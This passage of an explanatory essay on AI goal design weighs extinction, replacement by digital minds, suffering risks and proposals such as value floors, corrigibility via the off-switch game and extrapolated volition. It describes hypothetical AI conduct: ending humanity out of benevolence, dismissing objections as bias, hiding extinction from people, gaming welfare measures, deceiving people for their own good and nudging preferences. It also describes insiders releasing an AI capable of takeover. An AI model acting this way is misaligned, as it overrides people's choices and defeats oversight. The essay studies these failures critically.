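2. Self-conscious beings on this planet suffer, and their pleasures do not make up for it.
3. So non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings here.
4. People cannot see this, because evolution gave them a deep-rooted bias towards existing.
5. So a benevolent AI should act on the conclusion although people reject it.

In a German version from December that year, Metzinger (2017) says that the scenario is not a prediction and that he assigns it no empirical probability. The scenario is still useful because the AI in it has not malfunctioned. It cares about people and has not made an error such as mistaking a smiley for a human face.

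The argument depends most on its second premise. Without it, the fact that nobody suffers from not existing shows only that non-existence is harmless, and a happy life could still be better. Many people would reject the premise because they are glad to be alive, but the fourth step dismisses this evidence as the product of a bias towards existence. Such a bias is quite plausible, since animals that did not cling to life left few descendants. But it would make people overrate their lives whether those lives were good or bad, so it is no reason to think they are bad. An AI that treats every objection as a symptom of this bias also loses its main way of discovering that it is wrong.

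### The dispute of 2026

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary published on 9 September, argues that the replacement of humanity by happier minds has become a practical danger. A forum discussion of the essay, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, names Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as its author. The essay's argument runs from a theory to the people who may hold it:

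1. Total utilitarianism gives no special weight to humans.
2. AIs may come to experience more pleasure per watt than humans do.
3. The theory would then favour giving AIs the resources that humans need.
4. Many influential people at AI companies hold utilitarian-inspired views.
5. Faced with a choice, some of them might risk human extinction for a much happier universe.

The essay describes how such a choice could arise. The public votes to limit AIs' power and keep humans in control of society. Some utilitarians at a company regard this as "lock-in", a permanent loss of the good that AIs could have achieved, and release an AI capable of taking control. They do not want anyone to die, but they accept the risk. The essay concludes that utilitarian influence in the industry is an insider threat, and that the US government may have good reason to block it once AI systems can do more of the research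 themselves. It does not explain how a government would identify the utilitarians, or how else it might use the power to vet employees' moral philosophy.

There is little evidence about what people in the industry believe. The essay cites one researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. The essay also names people with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, but says that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. Its claim that they would gamble with extinction is an inference.

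One reply in the forum discussion is that effective altruists worry about human extinction almost obsessively. Another is that a utilitarian can favour human survival because she doubts that AIs will have any well-being, or fears that they will suffer. The fear of suffering is a much stronger reason than the doubt about well-being. In the four futures, free humanity in A has a total happiness of 70 billion, and the digital minds in D have 9 trillion. If the digital minds have a chance *p* of being conscious and otherwise count for nothing, D's expected total happiness is 9*p* trillion, which is higher than A's whenever *p* is above about 0.8%. Even a strong sceptic about machine consciousness might not put *p* that low. But if the minds could also be miserable, at −9 each, the chance of misery would cancel an equal chance of happiness, so someone who thought the two about equally likely would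 prefer A.

A utilitarian can also wait. Suppose the digital minds would last a million centuries, with a 60% chance of being happy and a 40% chance of being miserable. If a century of research could improve the odds to 70% and 30%, it would double the average value of that future, while the delay would lose only a millionth of it. This is a good utilitarian reason to keep humans safe and in charge for now. It no longer applies once the research is finished, and it is weaker if people are likely to use their control to rule out digital minds for ever, which is the essay's concern.

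Another reply is that building an AI carelessly would not produce a happy universe. A misaligned superintelligence would pursue whatever arbitrary goal it had, so people who would welcome happy successors to humanity still need to work out how to give an AI the right goal.

Another objection in the discussion is that the essay assumes impartiality must be wrong because its implications are unwelcome, when slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied. The comparison is a fair warning, but freeing slaves did not require their owners to die out. One can also be impartial between humans and AIs and still reject replacement. Replacement follows only if creating a happy being counts as a benefit in the same way as helping one who already exists. Someone who denies this can give an existing digital mind the same consideration as a person and still see no reason to create a trillion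 more.

### Eigenism

The essay's alternative to utilitarianism is Eigenism, which Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, presents as an ethics for both humans and AIs. An agent should care about others in proportion to how much of its own pattern they carry, where the pattern includes its memories, values, relationships and projects. The value of an outcome to an agent with pattern *u* is

S_u = Σ c_u(*i*) × w(*i*)

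Here w(*i*) is the well-being of individual *i*, and c_u(*i*) is *i*'s connectedness to the pattern, from 0 to 1. An egoist gives herself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone 1.

Hendrycks proposes to measure connectedness by shared information, splitting the credit for each piece equally among everyone who carries it. Suppose half of Ada's pattern is memories that only she has, a quarter is memories she shares only with her sister, and a quarter is a language with 1,000 speakers, including both of them. Ada's connectedness to herself is then about 0.63, to her sister about 0.13, and to each other speaker 0.00025. By this measure, Ada should care roughly 500 times as much about her sister's well-being as about that of another speaker.

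For a whole community, the pattern includes its laws, history and culture. Because people share the credit for each piece, a huge number of newcomers cannot add up to a huge value. Hendrycks shows that if a very large population joins a community and shares only a fraction *g* of its pattern, the value changes by about

*g* × (w_new − w_old)

If the existing people have a well-being of 7 and the newcomers have 1, the result is a loss of 6*g*, no matter how many newcomers there are. Eigenism therefore does not imply that a vast population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than ours.

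Weighting well-being by the fraction of a community's pattern that is preserved protects us less well from minds that are much happier than we are. A community with a well-being of 7 that keeps its whole pattern has a value of 7. If digital minds replace everyone and preserve a fraction *g* of the pattern, the value is *g* times their well-being, which is higher than 7 whenever their well-being exceeds 7/*g*.

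| Well-being of the replacements | Share of our pattern above which replacement wins |
|---|---|
| 9 | 78% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 100 | 7% |

Eigenism thus answers Parfit's crowd better than it answers Nozick's monster. Hendrycks assumes that a utility monster would have no connection to our social fabric and so would count for nothing, however happy it was. But AIs that learned from human writing might carry much of our language and culture. It also matters whose pattern the AI uses. An AI that measures connectedness to *itself* protects people only as far as they share its history, which is why Hendrycks wants AIs to form long, private relationships with individual people.

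*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, which appeared before the essay, raises other objections. Similarity seems the wrong reason to care about anyone, because it implies that you should save a stranger's child instead of your own if the stranger's child is more like you. Splitting credit among copies also means that making a million copies of a man who is being tortured would hardly make things worse. If everyone were at −9, the formula above would count adding a large population at −8 as an improvement. On the critic's reading of Hendrycks's rough estimates, which Hendrycks calls illustrative, a person should count her own well-being about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger's.

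Better numbers might remove the last problem, but the torture case comes from splitting credit, which also stops large populations from outweighing small ones. Most people favour their own family and community without accepting this formula.

### What extinction would take away

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. With a population of 8 billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. If extinction is bad only because people die, the second war is about 1% worse than the first.

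Person-affecting views lead towards the lower estimate. On these views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who are never born lose nothing, so extinction is bad mainly for those alive when it happens. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the spirit of these views by saying that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. Shulman and Bostrom note that such a view gives us no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and a duty not to create them if they would harm people who already exist. An AI with a person-affecting goal would therefore have no reason to replace us with happier minds.

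Such an AI would also have little reason to keep the species going. If everyone freely stopped having children, it might look after the last generation very well and let humanity end with it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of the idea also gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Most people who like the idea therefore give existing people extra weight but still count everyone else.

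In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that extinction would take a great deal from the living even if it shortened nobody's life. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. A scientist who learned this might see little point in starting research on a cancer cure that would take fifty years. Scheffler thinks that much else would lose its point, and that the same would happen if humanity became infertile. People who are calm about their own deaths may be appalled that nobody will come after them.

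A happiness-maximising AI could keep the coming extinction secret, and it would then count no loss. The scientist would still feel that her work mattered, although nobody would live to use it. So Scheffler's argument gives an AI a reason to protect humanity only if its goal includes whether people's projects actually succeed. Digital successors might read a novelist's books but would have no use for a cure for cancer, so they could save only some of these projects.

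In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that a species with our capacities for language, reasoning, morality, art and science is worth preserving for its own sake. Similarly, people often want a language or an animal species to survive without thinking that twice as many speakers or tigers would make the world twice as good. This gives an AI a reason to preserve humanity, but not the total utilitarian's reason to create as many lives as possible. However, digital minds could have the same capacities, in which case Frick would need a further argument for why humans should be the ones to continue. People who feel that humanity is irreplaceable may care about its particular history, as a family might prefer its old house to a better new one.

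Writing in 1979 about the power that technology gives us, Hans Jonas argued that we have a duty to ensure humanity continues. He held that we must act so that the effects of our actions are compatible with the permanence of "genuine" human life on Earth. People may risk their own lives, in his view, but not the existence of humanity as a whole. Jonas would therefore forbid a gamble that a maximiser would accept, with a 50% chance of ending the world and a 50% chance of a paradise worth three times as much as the present world. His prohibition, like a survival constraint, needs a threshold, because almost any new technology carries some tiny risk to everyone. He also required that the human life preserved be genuine, and the survival of ten thousand people in a guarded enclosure would hardly meet that requirement.

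### A surviving future or a better one

Bostrom combines survival and value in a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". An OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. This is quite different from a survival goal. Future C, with its enclosure, is a catastrophe under maxipok although humans survive. Future D may be OK, since the digital minds also originate on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom observe that on many views where new happy lives have value, failing to create super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe. On such a view, future A would also fail if its ten billion free people never built digital minds.

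Maxipok works best if most futures that avoid catastrophe are about equally good. William MacAskill disputes this in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from the research organisation Forethought. He argues that a civilisation could survive and its people could be satisfied with it, yet it could still achieve only a small part of what was possible, for example because they were wrong about which beings matter morally. It may then be best to focus on improving the future we will have if we survive.

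Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation will on average achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Extinction counts as 0. The expected value is the chance of survival, *s*, multiplied by the value achieved, *v*:

| | Survival *s* | Achieved value *v* | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 10% | 0.08 | – |
| Perfect survival | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
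| Perfect value | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Perfecting value gains 36 times as much as perfecting survival. In general, the ratio is

*s*(1 − *v*) / ((1 − *s*)*v*)

The figure compares the gains from solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. For small improvements, a percentage point of survival adds 0.001 and a percentage point of value adds 0.008, so the advantage of improving value falls to a factor of eight. If survival were eight times as easy to improve, the same effort would do equal good on either. Survival could well be that much easier to improve, since people know roughly how to monitor for pandemics but disagree about what a perfect future would be. Survival also gives people a chance to correct their mistakes about what is valuable, a benefit the multiplication leaves out.

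The calculation also depends heavily on what counts as 100%. A total utilitarian might reserve that score for a universe full of super-beneficiaries. A flourishing human civilisation would then score close to zero, and "perfecting value" would mean something very like future D. Someone who agrees with Frick might give the same civilisation 80%, which makes the ratio 1 if survival is also at 80%. An AI told to improve the value of the future would have to take a side in the dispute over replacement before it could do this calculation.

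### Fates worse than extinction

So far, extinction has counted as zero and every future in which humans survive as something better. Sotala and Gloor argue that some of these futures would be worse than extinction. In surveys they cite, most seriously ill hospital patients said that conditions such as depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. Patients may be wrong about this, since people often adapt to illness better than they expect. But few people would doubt that years of torture followed by death are worse than death alone, and a whole civilisation could suffer something similar.

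Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than has ever existed on Earth. Most people need not be affected. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in torment, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, more than a million times the present human population. They distinguish s-risks from a "net suffering outcome", in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, and from a future in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones overall. A classical utilitarian might accept a period of net suffering if it led to a much longer happy one, but would always want to avoid a future with net suffering overall.

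Once futures can have negative value, survival can too. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 95% chance of a future worth 0.2 and a 5% chance of one worth −5. The average is

0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 5 = −0.06

When the chance of survival is 80%, the expected value is −0.048. Raising that chance to 100% lowers the expected value to −0.06. Cutting the chance of the terrible future from 5% to 1% instead raises the expected value to about 0.12. An AI with the survival goal would make the first change and be indifferent to the second.

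The sign of the result depends on a small probability and a large penalty, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence, so these invented figures do not show that anyone should hope for extinction. If the terrible future were worth −3 instead of −5, the average would be positive and there would again be a case for raising the chance of survival. An AI that ended humanity because of such an estimate could not undo the decision if the estimate was wrong, and it would have killed billions of people who wanted to live.

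Sotala and Gloor argue that people who fear extinction most and people who fear suffering most can agree on measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other, even though they would make different choices if they had to trade one against the other. Some of the work on making superintelligent AI safe does this, because an AI that does what its designers intended is less likely either to wipe people out or to keep them alive in misery.

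## Designs that combine survival, welfare and choice

An AI's designers don't have to make human survival or happiness its only goal. Some proposals add a limit, a veto or a second goal to keep the AI from sacrificing everything else for one goal. Others drop the fixed goal and have the AI learn what people want or follow the norms of a particular job.

### Floors under survival and freedom

The simplest combination requires the AI to keep extinction risk below a set limit and, within that limit, to help people live as well as possible. The limit of 1% per century discussed earlier rules out future D, but an AI that maximises human happiness within it still chooses B over A.

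To exclude B, the designer must also set a minimum level of autonomy. For example, everyone could be guaranteed the ability to refuse changes to their own brain and body, and to reverse such changes later.

| Future | Extinction risk of 1% or less | People can refuse and go back | Total human happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 70 billion |
| B | Yes | No | 100 billion |
| C | Yes | No | 40,000 |
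| D | No | Nobody left to ask | 0 |

Only A passes both tests. But a real AI would have far more than four futures to choose from, and if it maximised happiness, it would look for the happiest one that just passed both. It might give everyone in B a bedside switch to turn off the stimulation, knowing that the stimulation removes any wish to press it. The designer could then require a month without stimulation before anyone renews her consent. This is a real improvement, but the AI would then look for whatever scores highest under the new rule.

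In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) objects to short lists of principles in general. He says human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so even an AI that had learned ten of them perfectly would ignore the rest. His example is Williamson's humanoids, which protect people from harm and distress but care nothing for liberty. The objection is strongest when the list is the AI's whole goal. A short list of minimum guarantees can be enough if people, rather than an AI maximising some goal, decide what happens beyond them.

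*Position* proposes a floor of this kind, made up of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness. It argues that people with different values have reason to accept these requirements because almost any set of goals needs them to succeed. Above the floor, the AI defers to people's own values. An honest AI could not pass off the bedside switch as a free choice. But the floor doesn't include survival, and lawfulness protects people from an enclosure only while the law forbids one.

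### A conscience that subtracts points

The artificial conscience in the AI Safety Book penalises an action when its predicted well-being is too low. Write *Q*(*a*) for the reward the AI expects from action *a*, and *U*(*a*) for the well-being that a separate model predicts. With a threshold τ and a penalty γ, the adjusted value is

Q′(*a*) = Q(*a*) − γ if U(*a*) < τ, and Q(*a*) otherwise

One example is a voice assistant that earns reward for keeping a child entertained, with τ set at −4. The well-being score for the coin comes from the textbook, and the other figures are invented.

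| Suggestion | Expected reward | Predicted well-being | Value if γ = 5 | Value if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a coin to the prongs of a charger | 9 | −6 | 4 | 7 |
| Take a cold shower | 6 | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| Do a quiz | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The assistant suggests the shower if the penalty is 5, but still suggests the coin if the penalty is 2, because the coin's advantage over the shower is 3 points. The penalty has to exceed the largest advantage any harmful action could have, so no fixed penalty is large enough if rewards can grow without limit. The textbook also describes the conscience as blocking immoral actions, which amounts to an unlimited penalty.

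A fixed penalty also treats bad and worse actions alike. In the trolley problem, the textbook's scores are −4.6 for pulling the lever and −7.9 for leaving it. Both are below −4, so both actions lose the same number of points and the AI chooses between them by its original goal. A penalty that grew with the shortfall would work better, because pulling the lever falls 0.6 points short and leaving it falls 3.9 points short.

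The conscience suits an AI that might hurt people while pursuing another goal, such as an AI factory manager that poisons a river to save money. It is separate from the main system, so a fault in one need not affect the other. But it checks only for low well-being, so it would allow future B, where everyone scores 10. It would also allow a world without people, because nobody there has low well-being, unless the designer gave that world a bad score by hand.

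### Several kinds of well-being at once

In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) suggest that "make us happy" is a flawed goal partly because happiness is too narrow a target. Psychologists have a broader measure, PERMA, which covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Aliman and Kester think it implausible that people with paralysed smiles, electrodes in their pleasure centres or forced lobotomies would meet this standard.

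Suppose each of the five elements has a maximum score of 10 and the AI maximises their average. Someone who lies still under stimulation might score 10 for positive emotions and 0 for the rest, an average of 2. Someone with an ordinary good life who scores 7 on every element averages 7, so the AI can no longer succeed by supplying pleasure alone.

An AI that maximizes a plural measure of welfare could still use Nozick's experience machine. If researchers measure the elements of welfare by asking people, someone in the machine who believes that she has close friends and has written a great novel will report high scores for relationships and achievement. To rule out the machine, the AI would have to check whether the friends and the novel exist. A plural measure is harder to game because the AI must fake more things, but a powerful AI might be able to fake them all.

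Aliman and Kester also give two examples in which a plural goal fails without any faking. An AI told to make all people flourish could kill everybody, since nobody would then be failing to flourish. Or it could secretly carry out a genocide until only a few people remained, whose descendants would all flourish without knowing about it. Both outcomes would meet the goal because it depends only on the people who exist at the end, not on how the AI got there.

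Aliman and Kester propose having people score the whole path from the present through the action to the outcome, according to how it affects them now. People today would reject a secret genocide however well its survivors lived. Aliman and Kester suggest using virtual reality to help people judge possible futures, and revising the scores as society and science change. The approach resembles Hibbard's plan to have today's people rate simulated futures, but it explicitly scores the path as well as the outcome. People would need an accurate preview, since they can't object to a genocide that the preview leaves out. Aliman and Kester accept that people could never score every possible scenario, so the result would be an approximation.

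Designers could instead add autonomy to the list of goods. The AI Safety Book says that we should then rarely, if ever, conclude that imposing an experience on someone improves her life. It adds that if autonomy always overrides the other goods, it is unclear whether the list still contains several independent goods. If autonomy doesn't always override them, a large enough gain in pleasure or achievement will outweigh it. For a powerful AI, letting autonomy override the other goods seems safer, even if it is less satisfying as a theory of well-being.

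### Stopping short of the maximum

Another approach keeps the goal but limits how hard the AI pursues it, which reduces the damage a bad goal can do. A satisficer accepts any option that scores above a set level. If the level is a happiness of 7, it may choose A, but it has no reason to prefer A to B. A quantiliser, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the things that people ordinarily do by score and picks at random from the top fraction. If ordinary behaviour includes some disastrous act once in a million times, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% will choose that act at most once in 10,000 times. It is therefore very unlikely to wire up everyone's brain, which ordinary people almost never attempt. However, the risk adds up over many decisions, and the same caution would keep the AI from finding an unusual way to stop a pandemic.

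### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell thinks designers should not put values into machines at all, because an error could be catastrophic. In the passage Gardels quotes, he adds that machines with a model of each person's preferences should treat their predictions as uncertain and incomplete. He wants a machine that brings him the right pizza and doesn't accidentally destroy the human race. He doesn't consider human survival a moral dilemma, and he thinks machines could get most real dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe.

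Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose an AI could move Nora to another city, and thinks there is a 60% chance that this is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Moving her without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI asks, and Nora agrees only when the move is good for her, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, if *u* is the unknown value of an action to her,

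E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

The left side is the value of letting Nora decide, and the right side is the best the AI can do alone. Russell and colleagues analysed a version of this as the "off-switch game". If Nora reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the AI's plan is bad for her, so the AI has a reason to let her switch it off. A pleasure maximiser would instead treat the switch as an obstacle.

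The inequality assumes that Nora judges correctly. Suppose she misjudges 5% of the proposals that are good for her and 5% of those that are bad, and let *p* be the AI's confidence that the move is good. Asking is then worth 10.5*p* − 1 and acting without asking is worth 30*p* − 20, so acting is better once *p* is above about 0.97. An AI that was wrongly 99% sure would act without asking her, so the design depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated.

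Changing preferences are a deeper problem. The calculation treats *u* as fixed before the AI spoke to Nora. If the AI can talk her into liking the other city, her agreement may reflect its persuasiveness rather than what she wanted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a partial solution for changes that come from learning, in which the AI aims at what a person would prefer if she were better informed. But someone's values may also change through drift, a deliberate choice or a new way of life. Her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones, and the AI can't determine which to serve by observing her more.

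Russell's design has a clear advantage over a fixed goal in the four futures, because the AI would have to consider what people in the present world want before changing it, and most would presumably refuse B, C and D. The AI would protect humanity because people want humanity to continue, so it would not need a separate survival goal. This protection depends on how well the AI models people and how far it refrains from changing them.

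### What humanity would want if it knew more

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. Where these wishes agree, the AI would act on them rather than on people's present wishes.

In Yudkowsky's first example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfil his request without helping him, and Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI predicts that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the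 plan, so it doesn't count the murder as part of what he wants.

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which such predictions can become unreliable:

- Spread is uncertainty about what a person would want, as when she might or might not want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is inconsistency, as when she would reject the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the person as she is now.

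The proposal weighs how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity could block a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Preventing something would also require less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody now can understand. Yudkowsky says this would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying cheesecake, but would not justify filling people's lives with it. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

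He revised part of this within two days. He now saw the proposal as a starting procedure for asking people what they wanted in its place, and he worried that the rules about agreement would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. The aim was to keep the AI's makers from making a permanent mistake. For example, an AI built on the moral views of 1700 could, in principle, discover that its makers would have rejected slavery if they had understood more.

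But extrapolated wishes may never converge. Yudkowsky himself says that different possible future versions of the same Fred would probably write different AIs. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) questions whether humanity shares a hidden goal that an AI could uncover. It discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and find that they want the same thing. Real people feel violations of their local customs as strongly as violations of the moral core that cultures may share, so an AI that acted only on that core would leave out much of what they care about.

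*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) replies that people need not agree on everything. Groups with different values can live side by side if there are enough resources, though two people who both want the only apple may still come into conflict. People who want A's freedom could thus share a planet with people who choose B's electrodes, but not with a trillion digital minds that needed all the energy.

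Even if the wishes converged, people would struggle to check the result. Yudkowsky warns that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, yet he allows an AI to extrapolate much further than a person may. *Position* adds that an AI might deceive people for their own good after concluding that an improved humanity would approve. The paper's own floor would forbid this whatever the extrapolation showed, and people can already test a system's accuracy, whereas they can't compare a predicted volition with the real one. An AI that shuts down when the wishes conflict avoids imposing a bad answer but leaves humanity without its help.

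### Doing a job instead of serving humanity's preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that each AI system follow the norms of its role instead of one goal that covers everyone. The people the system affects should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant should act as a good assistant would.

The paper suggests that a good assistant would admit that it may not know what a person wants. If she faced a hard choice between two careers, it would help her understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It would respect her deeper values as well as her immediate requests, and let those values change without manipulating them. It would also consider other people, so if someone wanted to hurt another person in anger, it might try to dissuade them and refuse to help.

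According to the paper, developers already do something like this. Raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether it would improve their own lives. Their judgements are evidence about a standard for assistants, and it is a mistake for developers to treat those judgements as a measure of everything people want. Negotiated norms can also override a majority. For example, copyright holders could veto a chatbot's use of their stories even if most users would enjoy the results.

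This design avoids B, C and D by giving no system the task of optimising the world. The paper also argues that a single, impartially benevolent planner is politically unrealistic, because every developer able to build one answers to investors and governments. When people can't agree on norms, they can often run separate systems if these do little harm to others. If the harm to others is large, the paper expresses the hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards, and suggests using norms that they would hypothetically accept.

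Role norms leave much of the survival problem to politics. An assistant that follows them does nothing to stop a rival developer from building a dangerous maximiser. People would have to give that job to another system and agree on its limits. Powerful groups may also get the norms they prefer. The norms must remain rules for the assistant to follow, because an AI that maximised a score for "good assistance" would have a reason to make people need more of it.

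### Losing options to a helpful AI

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI can do what people intend and still leave them with less control over their lives. They define agency as having worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and the ability to achieve them. People's intentions depend partly on what an AI recommends, so an AI trying to satisfy those intentions can succeed by making them simpler.

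They illustrate this by simulating a person who has four options with the same long-run reward. The value she places on each option drifts at random, and over 10,000 choices she continues to use all four. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the option it estimates she values most, which slightly raises that option's value to her. Each increase is 1/200 the size of the random changes, but eventually she chooses the same option almost every time.

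Such a small nudge can matter because it accumulates, while random influences largely cancel. Roughly, if each random influence moves a value up or down by 1 unit, after 10,000 steps the value is typically about √10,000 = 100 units from where it started. A nudge of 1/200 of a unit that always goes the same way adds up to 50 units over the same 10,000 steps. When the AI used only the person's original values, the narrowing was weaker but still occurred. A hard limit on how far the AI could change the value of an option preserved her choices much better.

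The simulations show that this can happen, but the researchers built the nudging into them. The options were equally rewarding, so the simulated person lost variety but no reward. That is a very small loss if the options are lunches, but it would matter more if they were careers or political parties, or if the person later needed an option they had stopped considering.

The other designs are vulnerable in different ways:

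| Design | How people could lose options while it works as intended |
|---|---|
| Floors under survival and autonomy | They can refuse any change, but accept thousands of small ones |
| Artificial conscience | Having fewer options need not lower predicted well-being |
| PERMA | One engaging, meaningful way of life can score as well as many |
| Learning preferences and deferring to people | The AI's suggestions shape what people later want |
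| Coherent extrapolated volition | A prediction of what people would decide replaces their decision |
| Role norms | Millions of well-behaved assistants give similar advice |

Some of these designs already offer a partial answer. Yudkowsky says the AI should leave options open and wait where humanity's future choices are unpredictable. The ideal of a good assistant rules out manipulation, but it is less clear that it rules out gentle influence that nobody notices.

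Mitelut and colleagues want the AI to score agency separately. In their formula, an option that loses value counts for only a fraction ζ of its remaining value. Suppose someone has three options worth 5 each, 15 in total, and an action would change them to 12, 2 and 2. The plain total would rise to 16, so the AI would approve. If ζ is one half, the new total is only 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, so the AI would refuse.

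A large enough gain in the first option would still outweigh the losses. If ζ were made negative to prevent this, the AI would score higher by destroying an option than by damaging it. With ζ at −10, an option reduced to 2 subtracts 20 points, while one reduced to 0 subtracts nothing. Penalizing the amount lost would avoid this problem. Mitelut and colleagues also accept that nobody could compute the effect of every action on everyone's future, and suggest checking actions against agreed rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

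### Helping people flourish without deciding for them

More recent work tries to make people's control over their lives part of what an AI promotes. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes current safety work as a "floor without ceiling". Such work specifies what a system must not do, but a system can obey every prohibition and still flatter its users. The team wants AI to support flourishing, which it takes to include health, relationships, meaning and character as well as happiness.

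This could easily become paternalism, as Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge. Their safeguard is to let users and communities choose what the AI should help them become. One person may want an assistant that just follows instructions, while another may want one that holds her to a long-term plan even when she would rather give up. Unlike Yudkowsky, they don't assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint. They also discuss a 2025 argument by Edelman and colleagues that organisations and social institutions need to be aligned along with the models, since a well-designed assistant can still serve a company that profits from dependence.

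Laukkonen and colleagues suggest tracking users' sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others as early signs of whether an AI is helping. But Mitelut and colleagues point out that people can feel in control when they are not. An AI that maximised the feeling could give people many trivial choices and make the important ones itself.

Another of Laukkonen and colleagues' measures, which is harder to fake, is whether an AI helps someone finish a task while also building the skill to do it alone. Suppose two students each solve nine problems out of ten with an AI tutor, but without it one solves seven and the other three. Both may feel equally capable, but only the first has learned to manage without the tutor. The test works less well for tasks that people are happy never to learn. For those, Laukkonen and colleagues would also accept the ability to monitor and control the work at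 an expert level, which may be hard to achieve when the AI is far more capable than any expert.
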